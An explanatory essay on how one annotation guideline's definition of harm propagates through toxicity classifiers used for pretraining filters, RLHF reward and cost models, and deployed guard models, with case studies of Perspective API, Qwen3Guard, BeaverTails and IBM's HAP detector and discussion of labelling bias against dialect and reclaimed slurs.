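# How one annotation scheme's definition of harm carries through pretraining filters, reward models and moderation

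## Harm classifiers and the three places they are used

A harm classifier is a model that scores or labels text by how harmful it is. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use harm classifiers at up to three points: on the web text a model will learn from, on the answers it produces during training, and on its conversations with the public after release. Each classifier learns what counts as harmful from example texts that annotators (people or other language models) have marked as harmful or harmless by following a written labelling guideline. Good labels cost money, so developers have a reason to use the same classifier or labels at more than one point. If the guideline overlooks a kind of harm, that harm can then be missed everywhere the classifier or labels are reused.

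The post "intergenerational [SLUR] friendships are soooo important" comes from a collection that Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) describe in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. They built it from tweets that Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier, had scored as highly toxic, all by people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles. The masked word is a reclaimed slur, an insult that members of the group it targets have taken over for their own use. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) separates two such uses, one for camaraderie inside the group and one for pride in belonging to it. The post is warm if its author belongs to the group but could be a sneer if the author doesn't, so Dorn and colleagues had annotators judge each text twice, once under each assumption.

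The high score is real, but the following example is hypothetical. A developer has one classifier, which gives the post 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and treats any score of 0.5 or above as harmful. The post is on a web page that the developer has downloaded for training, and the filter removes the whole page. Some months later, while the developer is training the model to hold conversations, a prompt asks for a caption to a photo of two friends, thirty years apart in age, who use the word for themselves. The model writes the sentence from the post as one of several candidate captions, the classifier scores it as harmful, and training makes similar sentences less likely. After release, a user pastes the post into the chat to ask for a Spanish translation and gets a notice that the request breaks the rules. The developer has acted against the post all three times because of judgements that annotators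 made about different texts.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and moderation after release

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a pretrained model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" adds George W. Bush and then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar facts, much as a web page might. Because the model learns so much from this text, developers filter it first. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) sorts these filters by type. Some drop any passage that contains a word from a list, some drop whole websites by their address, and some run a toxicity classifier.

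At this stage the classifier scores a sentence or a document, usually with no information about who wrote it or for whom, and a separate rule turns the score into a decision. *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (Tillmann, Trivedi and Bhattacharjee, 2024) describes a rule with two cut-offs: a document is removed if more than a certain percentage of its sentences score above a threshold. Such a rule would keep the post about friendships in the middle of a long article but remove it when it makes up most of a short page. Developers can also rewrite high-scoring text instead of removing it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes adding context to harmful passages to explain the harm, so that the facts in them stay available.

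Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes later and trains the text-predictor to answer questions the way people like. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train the model on example questions with good answers. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, which rates how good an answer is with a single number. In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

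A harm classifier can be used in that last step. Developers can use its score as the reward, inverted so that harmless text earns more, or combine it with a score for helpfulness. They can also use it as a cost model, whose score the training has to keep below a limit. The feedback then comes directly from the classifier, and human judgement affects it indirectly, through the labels used to train the classifier. The classifier reads the prompt and text that the model has just written, rather than a web page, and its score is used to adjust the model. In the simplest version in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, an answer earns 1 if the classifier rates both the model's reasoning and its final text as safe, and 0 otherwise. If a developer uses the raw score instead, there is no cut-off. An answer with a harm score of 0.3 then earns less than one with 0.1,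 although a filter with a limit of 0.5 would have let both through.

After a language model is released, the classifier works as a guard model that runs alongside it and is usually separate from it. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) divides this job into prompt moderation, which judges the user's request, and response moderation, which judges the model's answer in light of that request. Here the classifier can at least use some of the conversation around a text. Guard models differ considerably in their output, as *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) shows. Google's ShieldGemma returns the probability that a text violates a policy written into its prompt. Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and a category of hazard. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives yes-or-no answers about the request and the response without naming a category. Qwen3Guard has a third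 label, "controversial", for texts on which reasonable policies differ, and one variant checks an answer token by token while the language model is still writing it.

Whoever runs the application decides what happens next. In the documentation for its moderation models, OpenAI mentions filtering the content, sending the request for review and taking action against accounts. The language model keeps generating text as usual, and OpenAI tells developers to check the moderation results before showing the output to anyone.

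The stages differ in whether anyone notices an error and can complain about it. A user whose translation request fails sees the failure and may post about it, but nobody notices when a pretraining filter wrongly removes one page from a corpus of billions of pages.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier gives each text a score, and its users treat the text as harmful if the score reaches a threshold. Tillmann and colleagues illustrate this with four sentences about "those people". "Very nice indeed" scores 0.0003, "very bad indeed" 0.3588, "shamelessly bad indeed" 0.6120, and a version with a swear word 0.9836. With a threshold of 0.5, the last two count as harmful. At 0.3 the second sentence does too, and at 0.7 only the one with the swear word does. Moving the threshold leaves the classifier unchanged but changes the operational definition of harm, which is what the labels, classifier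 and threshold together count as harmful in practice.

Classifiers can over-flag, marking harmless text as harmful, or under-flag, letting harmful text pass. Developers count these errors by running the classifier on texts that annotators have already labelled. The following invented example uses 1,000 texts, of which annotators marked 100 as harmful, and one classifier at two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
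|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged (true positives) | 80 | 45 |
| Harmless but flagged (false positives) | 40 | 5 |
| Harmful but passed (false negatives) | 20 | 55 |
| Harmless and passed (true negatives) | 860 | 895 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, 80 out of 120 at the lower threshold. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches, 80 out of 100. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. Google tells developers that improving precision often worsens recall and vice versa, and that the right balance depends on how serious each kind of error is. A developer with more web pages than it needs can favour recall and lose some good ones. *Safety Pretraining* does this by running two classifiers over its corpus and keeping the higher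 of the two scores. The operator of a chatbot that keeps refusing ordinary requests will probably favour precision.

In the definition of precision, texts that "really are harmful" are those the annotators marked as harmful under their guideline. Suppose that ten of the 900 harmless texts are friendly posts with a reclaimed slur, and that the classifier, at the threshold of 0.5, flags all ten. They make up a quarter of its false positives, but correcting them all would only raise F1 from 0.73 to 0.76, a gain that is easy to overlook next to the usual differences between classifiers. Now suppose that the guideline had counted any slur as harmful. The annotators would have marked the ten posts as harmful, and the posts would move to the top row of the table. F1 would rise to 0.78 with no change in the classifier's output, because the annotators would have misread the same ten posts as the classifier.

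Precision also depends on how common harmful text is where the classifier runs. In the invented test, one text in ten is harmful. If the share on the open web were one in a hundred, a million texts would include 10,000 harmful ones, and the same classifier at the threshold of 0.5 would flag 8,000 of them. With the same rate of false alarms as before (40 in 900), it would also flag 44,000 harmless texts. Precision would drop to about 0.15, and the filter would discard more than five harmless texts for each harmful one. A classifier with decent precision on a test set of chat messages can therefore have poor precision on a corpus, even if it makes the same decision about any given text in both places.

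### Four things that stages can share

"The same definition of harm" can mean at least four things, and they tie the stages together to very different degrees.

The three uses are most tightly linked when they share a single set of model weights, the numbers in the classifier that training has fixed. Tillmann and colleagues at IBM describe one detector as a corpus filter, a source of reward and a way to steer what a model writes. With the same weights, the same input gets the same score wherever the developer runs the classifier. The thresholds can still differ, so a corpus filter set at 0.5 can remove a text that scores 0.6 while a guard set at 0.8 lets it through. But changing the threshold doesn't change how the texts rank. If the friendly post scores 0.9 and a veiled threat scores 0.4, no threshold lets the post through and stops the threat.

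Developers can also train separate classifiers on the same labels. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Detoxify was trained on labelled comments that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, had released for public competitions. The toxicity filter for Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, was also trained on Jigsaw's comments, according to Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. Two such classifiers can disagree about a text, since one may do little more than weigh individual words while the other uses the whole sentence, but both have been trained on any consistent mistakes the annotators made. Developers can also use an existing classifier to label new texts and then train another classifier on those labels, which passes on the first classifier's judgements.

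A guideline can be reused without any labels. Another team can give the same instructions to new annotators, who will interpret some passages differently from the first group. A developer can also put the instructions in the prompt of a guard model such as ShieldGemma, which applies them to each incoming text. Using a prompt makes the definition easier to see and, in principle, easier to edit. Hartmann and colleagues add that it also lets whoever writes the prompt choose the definition. Two stages that share only a guideline might well classify the friendly post differently, particularly if the guideline doesn't cover reclaimed slurs.

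Systems are most loosely linked when they share only a list of categories, such as hate, violence and sexual content. Llama Guard 3 takes its hazard categories from a public taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and anybody else can adopt the same headings. But a heading alone does little to specify what counts as harmful. Chance and Chang observe that WildGuard's documentation has a category for toxic language and hate speech but doesn't define it. Two systems can both have a "hate" category and still treat the post about friendships in opposite ways.

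Reusing a classifier's weights usually means also inheriting the labels it was trained on, along with the guideline and categories behind those labels. Sharing the categories does not imply sharing the labels or the weights, so the statement that two stages "use the same taxonomy" is weak evidence that they treat any particular text alike.

### What reuse might do, and what would show it

Reusing one guideline across stages saves labelling costs and helps developers avoid training a model to write sentences that their own guard then blocks. Correcting the shared guideline could in principle improve every stage at once. But if the guideline is too narrow, or wrong about some kind of speech, that error can also pass from stage to stage.

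To test whether sharing fixes one operational definition of harm across a model's life, one can run the same texts through each stage's classifier and threshold and measure how often the decisions match. A match is likely if the classifiers have identical weights, but identical category headings are almost no evidence that decisions will match. Even a match does not prove that reuse caused it. Two classifiers developed independently may both flag a friendly post containing a slur because slurs appeared mostly in insults in both sets of training data. Attributing the match to sharing also requires knowing the label lineage, the record of which guideline, annotators or earlier model each classifier's labels came from.

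Saying that the definition spreads unnoticed means only that the usual measurements would not reveal the problem, and the ten posts in the invented test show one way this can happen. A developer might still know that one guideline serves all three stages, and have good reasons for it. Testing the claim requires a disagreement set, which consists of texts that two guidelines, or two classifiers, label differently. The post about friendships belongs in such a set if every slur is harmful under one guideline, while under the other the label depends on who is speaking. A message that is a threat under every sensible guideline can be used to measure how well the classifier works, but it can't show whose definition the classifier has learned.

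## How a labelling guideline becomes a harm score

The developers of a harm classifier start from a concept, a broad and contested idea such as toxicity. They turn it into a construct, an explicit statement of what they want to measure, and then build an instrument to measure it. Hartmann and colleagues take this division from the social sciences and use it to examine classifiers. The instrument consists of a labelling guideline, the annotators who apply it, a rule for combining their answers into one label per text, a classifier trained on those labels, and a threshold. Together these parts determine the operational definition, which can differ greatly from the construct even if nobody intended it to.

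Jigsaw's Perspective API is a good example of these steps because Jigsaw published more about it than most companies do about their classifiers. The free web service, launched in 2017, takes a short text and returns scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult and threat. News sites used it to sort comments, and it became the usual measure of toxicity in research. It will run until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

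### What Jigsaw asked its annotators

Rieder and Skop recount in *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021) that Perspective's developers met women whom Gamergate, a harassment campaign, was trying to silence, and concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations. Perspective's definition of toxicity reflects that specific harm. In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment counts as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

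That definition already leaves out much of what other people would call harmful. A calm explanation of how to make a nerve agent isn't rude and probably won't make anyone leave a discussion. The link between toxicity and leaving is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds led them to spend less time there. An insult may drive one reader away and keep another reading, but the definition treats its effect as a property of the text.

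The public definition has two conditions, and a comment has to meet both. The annotators' instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, also covered any comment "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". As Hartmann and colleagues point out, this meant that meeting either condition was enough. Suppose that 10% of the comments on a site are rude, 6% are likely to make someone leave, and 4% are both. The public definition covers 4% of the comments and the annotators' version covers 12%, so the labels are broader than the construct, even though the construct was narrower than the concept. Under the annotators' version, "Your maths is idiotic, try again" counts as toxic even in a forum where everybody talks like that and nobody leaves. So does a courteous post arguing that women make poor engineers. A developer who has read only the website might not expect either comment to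 be labelled toxic.

Jigsaw didn't put the same question to all its annotators, either. It also had raters label about two million comments from a platform called Civil Comments. According to slides published by Data Council, they had to decide whether each comment was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make you leave a discussion". This wording brings back the "and". It also uses "you" instead of "a user", which can change the answers considerably. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers about tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. In 26.9% of the answers the tweet was offensive to the worker, and in 42.5% it could be offensive to anyone.

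Jigsaw trained a separate set of Perspective models on labels unrelated to either question. These labels came from the archive of the *New York Times*, whose moderators had for years tagged rejected comments with a reason, such as "inflammatory". A former community editor told Rieder and Skop that the moderators would probably have used more specific tags if they had known what the tags would be for.

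### Who answers, and what a vote leaves out

For Perspective's main toxicity model, workers on the crowdsourcing site Crowdflower rated comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, with eight examples to guide them. They saw each comment without the conversation it came from.

An annotator in that position can't tell whether the person who wrote the post about friendships belongs to the group the slur targets. The annotator also can't always tell whether someone is using an insult or quoting it to object. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* reports a test by academic researchers in which Perspective correctly classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of such objections. The test covers the finished product, so it can't separate the annotators' errors from the classifier's.

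In a 2019 experiment, Sap and colleagues isolated the annotators' effect by having a different set of workers label the same 1,351 tweets under each version of the instructions. When workers were told nothing about the author, they said in 42.5% of their answers that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1% when workers were asked to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may just have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. Still, a sentence or two of instruction changed about one answer in ten.

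Newer schemes require more of annotators. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators see a comment with its context and first decide whether people might perceive it as toxic. They then identify the toxic implication or answer that they find none. At this second step, annotators can notice if they reacted only to a swear word.

Annotators' beliefs also affect the labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and fill in questionnaires. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. White and Black annotators did not differ measurably in how offensive they found posts in African American English, so a pool balanced by race could still produce skewed labels. In a small follow-up with 571 posts, Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated more closely with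 racism ratings from people high on the scale (0.29) than from people low on it (0.17), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so I would not rely much on it.

 

Jigsaw has not documented who its annotators were, so nobody outside the company can trace the pattern back to them.

Jigsaw then merged the ten or more answers for each comment into a single label, which removed disagreement from the data. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), three pools of raters who differed in identity rated the same 25,500 comments. African American and LGBTQ raters gave significantly different ratings from people in neither group, according to a summary in *DICES Dataset* by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023).

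Deciding a label by vote hides how much the raters disagreed. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) counts a Civil Comments post as toxic when at least half of its raters do, and most posts have four raters. Suppose that 40% of all possible raters would call a post toxic. The chance that at least two of four random raters do so is 1 − 0.6⁴ − 4 × 0.4 × 0.6³, or about 52%. The label is close to a coin toss, yet the classifier receives it in the same form as the label on a death threat. With a thousand raters, the post would almost always be labelled non-toxic, but the label still wouldn't show that about 40% of them disagreed. Jigsaw conceded in the text for one of its competitions on Kaggle, a data science site, that majority voting "discards meaningful information".

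The choice of raters also affects the labels. In Aroyo and colleagues' own dataset, 104 usable raters and an in-house safety expert each judged the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. The expert's label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. In 30%, only the expert found the conversation unsafe, and in 4%, only the crowd did. People had written these conversations to provoke the chatbot, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary text. But a developer who replaced one set of labels with the other would change the labels on about a third of the training examples without changing any of the text.

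### What the classifier learns from the labels

A classifier is trained on labels without the reasons behind them. Perspective's model represents words as lists of numbers based on how people use them, and learns which combinations tend to occur in texts labelled toxic. It can therefore learn a prejudice that no annotator had.

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), a paper by Jigsaw's own researchers, reports that early models gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but in only 0.5% of comments overall. If about 9.6% of the comments were toxic, as in the paper's test set, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were labelled toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58). Those labels could all be correct, because people on Wikipedia's discussion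 pages used the word mostly as an insult, but the model learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained such identity terms. AUC, the probability that a model scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one, rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on made-up sentences with identity terms and barely changed on ordinary comments. Results on real comments were mixed, according to the Data Council slides, and some of the bias remained in short ones. The repair also works only for terms that someone thought to list, in this case 51.

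Labels may be unreliable when the text is in dialect. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowd workers had sorted into hate speech, offensive and neither. Among tweets the workers had not marked as offensive, the classifier labelled 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, probably because the workers had labelled most of those tweets offensive, so a classifier that flags nearly all of them usually matches the workers' labels. If the workers over-flagged the dialect, the 46.3% figure understates how often the classifier wrongly flags it.

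The researchers identified the dialect from vocabulary, which makes it hard to separate from the swear words that often come with it. But they also tested tweets by people who had stated their race, and the classifier was 1.5 times as likely to call a tweet offensive when its author was African American. Perspective showed a similar bias in the same paper. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, while "What's up, bro!" got 7% and a greeting with a reclaimed slur got 90%. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber also found systematic racial bias in classifiers they trained on five sets of labelled tweets (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019).

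Harm scores can also be too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi insult that Perspective scored at 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

### From score to decision

Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a submitted text, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation omits. That is about 80 or 90 words of English, enough for most comments. But if a developer submitted a whole article, a threat beyond that limit had no effect on the score.

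Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a set of texts that was half toxic and half harmless, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that the resulting scores track neither agreement among people nor how common toxicity is. Their reading conflicts with Perspective's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, where a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic.

If the scores are accurate probabilities on that balanced set, a score of 0.8 means the odds are 4 to 1 that the text is toxic. In Yue's Civil Comments data, only 7.6% of comments are toxic, so the same score means odds of 4 × 7.6/92.4, or about 0.33 to 1, which is a probability of about 25%. This matters to anyone who chooses a threshold based on how sure they want to be that a text is toxic.

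Users of the score choose the threshold. In Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to software for comment sections, the default is 0.8. If a comment scores above that, the commenter gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it, and if the new version still scores above 0.8, a human moderator decides. This is consistent with advice from Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, against automated moderation because the models make too many errors. A filter that deletes everything above 0.8 applies the same threshold without the warning, the chance to rewrite or the human review.

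### When models write the labels

Developers now often get their labels from language models instead of people. A model given the same guideline as human raters can apply it differently. Yue gave Claude Haiku 5.5 the question and definitions that the Civil Comments raters had used, which don't mention second-person address. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

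Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's guard model, relies on model-written labels at a much larger scale. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a labelling process that starts from a written policy with nine categories of harm. One category, "unethical acts", covers hate speech, insults, discrimination and much else. The dataset contains 1.19 million prompts and responses, some labelled by people. Language models wrote many of the prompts, partly in matched pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Several Qwen models then voted on the unlabelled texts, and their combined labels reached an F1 above 0.9 on a human-annotated set.

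That is good agreement, but the Qwen models come from one developer and probably share much of their training data, so they may well make the same mistakes. Comparing their labels with human labels can reveal such mistakes only for the kinds of text in the human set, and the team describes its set of reference samples as small.

The "controversial" label comes from a further step:

1. The team splits the training data into two halves.
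2. On each half it trains a strict model and a loose one, by changing the proportion of safe to unsafe examples.
3. The models trained on one half label the other half. Where strict and loose predictions conflict, the text becomes "controversial".
4. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, helps to correct errors in the resulting labels.

The report contradicts itself on the second step. The team first says that adding safe examples makes a model more permissive, then says it made its strict models by adding safe examples, so one of the two statements must be a mistake.

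More importantly, the label is meant for texts on which reasonable policies differ, but in practice it marks texts near the point where two versions of one classifier give different results. If both versions flag every slur, the post about friendships is simply labelled "unsafe", however much people disagree about it. As with Perspective's "and" and "or", the construct and the operational definition have the same name but cover different texts.

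The extra label is still useful, because whoever runs the guard can count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On prompts from an OpenAI moderation benchmark, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 81.3 in loose mode and 68.8 in strict mode. On the Aegis benchmark, it scores 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. The people who labelled the two benchmarks evidently applied different thresholds for what counts as unsafe, so neither mode suits both. The team's reported average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode for each benchmark, which a developer can identify only after seeing the labels.

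### Prescribing one reading or collecting many

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that anyone who commissions labels should decide in advance what they are for. Descriptive annotation collects annotators' own views, as a survey does. In prescriptive annotation, all annotators apply one view, set out in the guideline. To show the difference, the researchers had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely.

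| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The definition with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

In the middle row, annotators who had only a short definition agreed no better than people giving their own opinion. Perspective's annotators had one sentence and eight examples, which is closer to the short definition than to the detailed guidelines. Their labels probably reflected their own opinions, but users took them as judgments made against a standard.

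Röttger and colleagues note that getting a representative picture of opinion on each text would take dozens or even hundreds of annotators. Developers can train a classifier on the share of annotators who chose each label instead of the majority's choice, which preserves the disagreement in the score. But a filter must either keep a page or drop it, so somebody still has to decide how large a minority must label a page harmful before the filter drops it.

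A good reply to much of the criticism in this section is that an operator may want the rule as written. The operator of a children's game, for example, may want to ban every slur, reclaimed or not, and a classifier that flags the post about friendships is then working as intended. Annotators who disagree with the rule are not a problem as long as they apply it. Röttger and colleagues add that a written guideline makes the chosen view visible, so people can examine it and object, which they can't do when the labels come from a vote among anonymous crowd workers.

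The reply works when the owner states the guideline and the labels follow it. Perspective's labels don't follow its stated guideline, since its annotators used a different test from the one on the website. Other companies have failed to state their guidelines. The public saw the 300 pages of rules for Facebook's moderators in 2021 because a whistleblower shared them. Even detailed rules leave gaps that annotators fill with their own judgement, and Sap and colleagues point to datasets with detailed definitions that are still biased against African American English. The operator of the children's game chose a rule for one game, but a developer who uses the labels to clean a pretraining corpus applies that rule to the web, for which nobody chose it.

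## Documented cases of one definition serving several stages

Developers reuse definitions of harm, but most published cases cover only two of the three stages. The evidence is best for shared labels, because researchers who release a dataset usually also report what they trained on it. The evidence for shared weights consists largely of proposals and of product names that may refer to several versions of a classifier.

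### IBM's detector for hate, abuse and profanity

IBM's detector gives each sentence a single score for hate, abuse and profanity (HAP). Tillmann and colleagues describe using it to filter a corpus, reward a model and steer what the model writes, all of which need a fast classifier. A small English version filtered 50 files from a collection of books in 574 seconds, compared with 1,958 seconds for a version of ordinary size.

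The reward would be the "non-HAP" score, the detector's probability that a text is free of hate, abuse and profanity. Steering adds this score to the language model's own score for each candidate sentence and needs no further training. In one example, BART, an open language model, completes a sentence that begins "Arabs always smell like". BART scores an obscenity highest, at −1.08, ahead of "roses" at −1.41. Adding their non-HAP scores, 0.16 and 0.86, brings the totals to −0.92 and −0.55, so "roses" ranks first.

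Tillmann and colleagues call the result "pleasant and acceptable". It is still a sweeping claim about an ethnic group, and it apparently scores well because it contains no insulting words. A developer who used the detector for all three purposes would keep such sentences in the corpus, reward them in training and prefer them in the output.

The detector's training labels do not come from a single guideline. IBM used Jigsaw's comments, among other datasets. To get more data for other languages, it also took sentences from the web and labelled them HAP if they contained a word from a list of toxic terms, and harmless otherwise. This method labels every sentence containing a listed slur as harmful, even when the slur is reclaimed, as in the post about friendships. IBM then trained a multilingual classifier on all of this data, ran it over hundreds of millions of sentences and had annotators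 remove false positives from the high-scoring ones. Tillmann and colleagues mention no similar check of low-scoring sentences, so an insult without a listed word could easily remain labelled harmless. For languages without labelled data, such as Japanese, they machine-translated English posts and kept the English labels.

It is unclear how much of the three-part plan IBM has carried out. Tillmann and colleagues introduce these applications as ways the models "are currently being used", but write that the detector "can" score a corpus and that the reward "could" be the non-HAP score. They don't name a released model that IBM trained this way.

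IBM has described other tools for some of its Granite language models. *Granite Code Models* (2024) reports that IBM counted HAP keywords in each code file, including the comments, and dropped files with too many. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy et al., 2024) presents a family of guard models for which IBM collected new labels. Three annotators judged each prompt and response under a guideline that separates profanity from violence and bias, and also tells them to mark anything "unsafe by common-sense". The keyword list, the detector and the guard models all cover profanity, but one may well flag a text that the other two pass.

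### One set of labels for a guard and a cost model

BeaverTails, a dataset from Peking University, is the best-documented case of shared labels. More than 70 crowdworkers judged answers that the language model Alpaca-7B had written to provocative questions (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They judged each question and answer together, so a dangerous question with a responsible answer could count as safe. They checked every pair against 14 categories of harm, from animal abuse to "controversial topics, politics", and could label it safe only if they saw no risk in any category.

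Workers then ranked several answers to the same question, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every answer labeled safe had to come above every answer labeled unsafe.

Ji and colleagues used these judgements to train two kinds of harm classifier. One is a moderation model, which labels new question-answer pairs as safe or unsafe. The other is a cost model for reinforcement learning, which learns from both the rankings and the safety labels. To learn from the labels, it minimises −log σ(s·C), where C is the cost that the model assigns, s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to this loss, and one with a cost of −2 adds 2.13. Training therefore pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below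 it, so zero on the cost scale represents the annotators' line between safe and unsafe.

Suppose a worker labels an answer containing the post about friendships as "hate speech, offensive language". The answer must then rank below every safe answer to the same question. From the same label, the cost model learns to give the answer a positive cost, and the moderation model learns to flag it.

In the larger version of the dataset, where each pair has 3.34 annotations on average, workers agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time but on the harmlessness ranking only 60.91% of the time. Random guessing between two answers would give 50% agreement, and some of the agreement on rankings must come from the rule that safe answers rank above unsafe ones. If a fifth of the comparisons were between a safe answer and an unsafe one, and everyone followed the rule on those, agreement on the rest would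 be about 51% ((60.91 − 20) / 80). The rankings may therefore contain little information beyond the safety labels, though the one-fifth share is an assumption.

In 82.57% of comparisons in one experiment, however, GPT-4 judged the model's answers more harmless after reinforcement learning with the cost model than before. When the researchers replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category, the figure was at most 64.50%. Either the rankings contain more information than the agreement rate suggests, or the 14 classifiers were a poor way to use the labels. Ji and colleagues lean towards both explanations, crediting the rankings but also noting that an answer flagged in several categories isn't necessarily worse than one flagged in a single category.

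These experiments used the smaller version of the dataset, in which only one worker labelled each of the 30,207 pairs. The cost model put 95.62% of held-out answers on the correct side of zero, so it matched the labels more often than workers in the larger version matched each other. That can happen if quality-control staff had made the labels more uniform, or if answers to the same question appeared in both the training and test data. The figure measures how well the model learned this team's labels. Another team might label some answers differently, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their workers had similar cultural backgrounds.

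### Labels inherited from Jigsaw and Qwen3Guard

Jigsaw's labelled comments are the most widely used annotations in these cases. Detoxify and the Dolma filter were both trained on them, and IBM's detector was partly trained on them. Hartmann and colleagues report that Detoxify's developers warn users that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". The Dolma filter is part of the published recipe for that pretraining corpus, according to Stranisci and colleagues. One company's annotations have therefore influenced a free toxicity classifier, a pretraining filter and a proposed reward, though these products come from different organisations.

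Demand for ready-made classifiers is concentrated as well. *HateBench* (2025), a benchmark of hate speech detectors, found 62 English-language detectors on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Seven of them accounted for 97.3% of the 98,861 downloads in one month. Only four of those seven had a definition of hate that matched the paper's, so concentrated demand doesn't mean the detectors share one definition.

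In a more recent case, the labels came from a guard model. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) built StreamGuard to stop a harmful answer before the harmful part appears. Given a fragment such as "To build a bomb, first you must", it estimates how harmful the rest is likely to be. To create training targets, the researchers cut answers off at various points and had four language models write four continuations each. Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, scored all 16, and the average became the target. If 12 continuations scored 1 and four scored 0, the target would be 0.75.

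Strict mode treats "controversial" texts as unsafe, so StreamGuard can't learn Qwen3Guard's distinction between controversial and unsafe texts from these targets. For complete answers, it was trained on labels from four existing datasets, including BeaverTails. Some of its labels therefore trace back through Qwen3Guard to the Qwen models that had voted on Qwen3Guard's own training labels, while the rest trace back to several separate groups of annotators and their guidelines.

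StreamGuard's results on prompts resemble those of Qwen3Guard in strict mode. On the OpenAI moderation benchmark, the largest StreamGuard model has an F1 of 75.0, while the comparable Qwen3Guard model scores 74.0 in strict mode and 80.3 in loose mode. On Aegis, StreamGuard scores 88.5 and Qwen3Guard 85.7 (strict) or 75.5 (loose). The resemblance probably comes from the four datasets, because the researchers used Qwen3Guard's scores only for unfinished answers. Without the published lineage, an outsider would likely have attributed the resemblance to Qwen3Guard.

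Kavumba and colleagues also trained guards based on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, reusing the targets they had made for a guard based on Meta's Llama. Anyone who uses such targets adopts Qwen3Guard's judgements, even if they never run Qwen3Guard.
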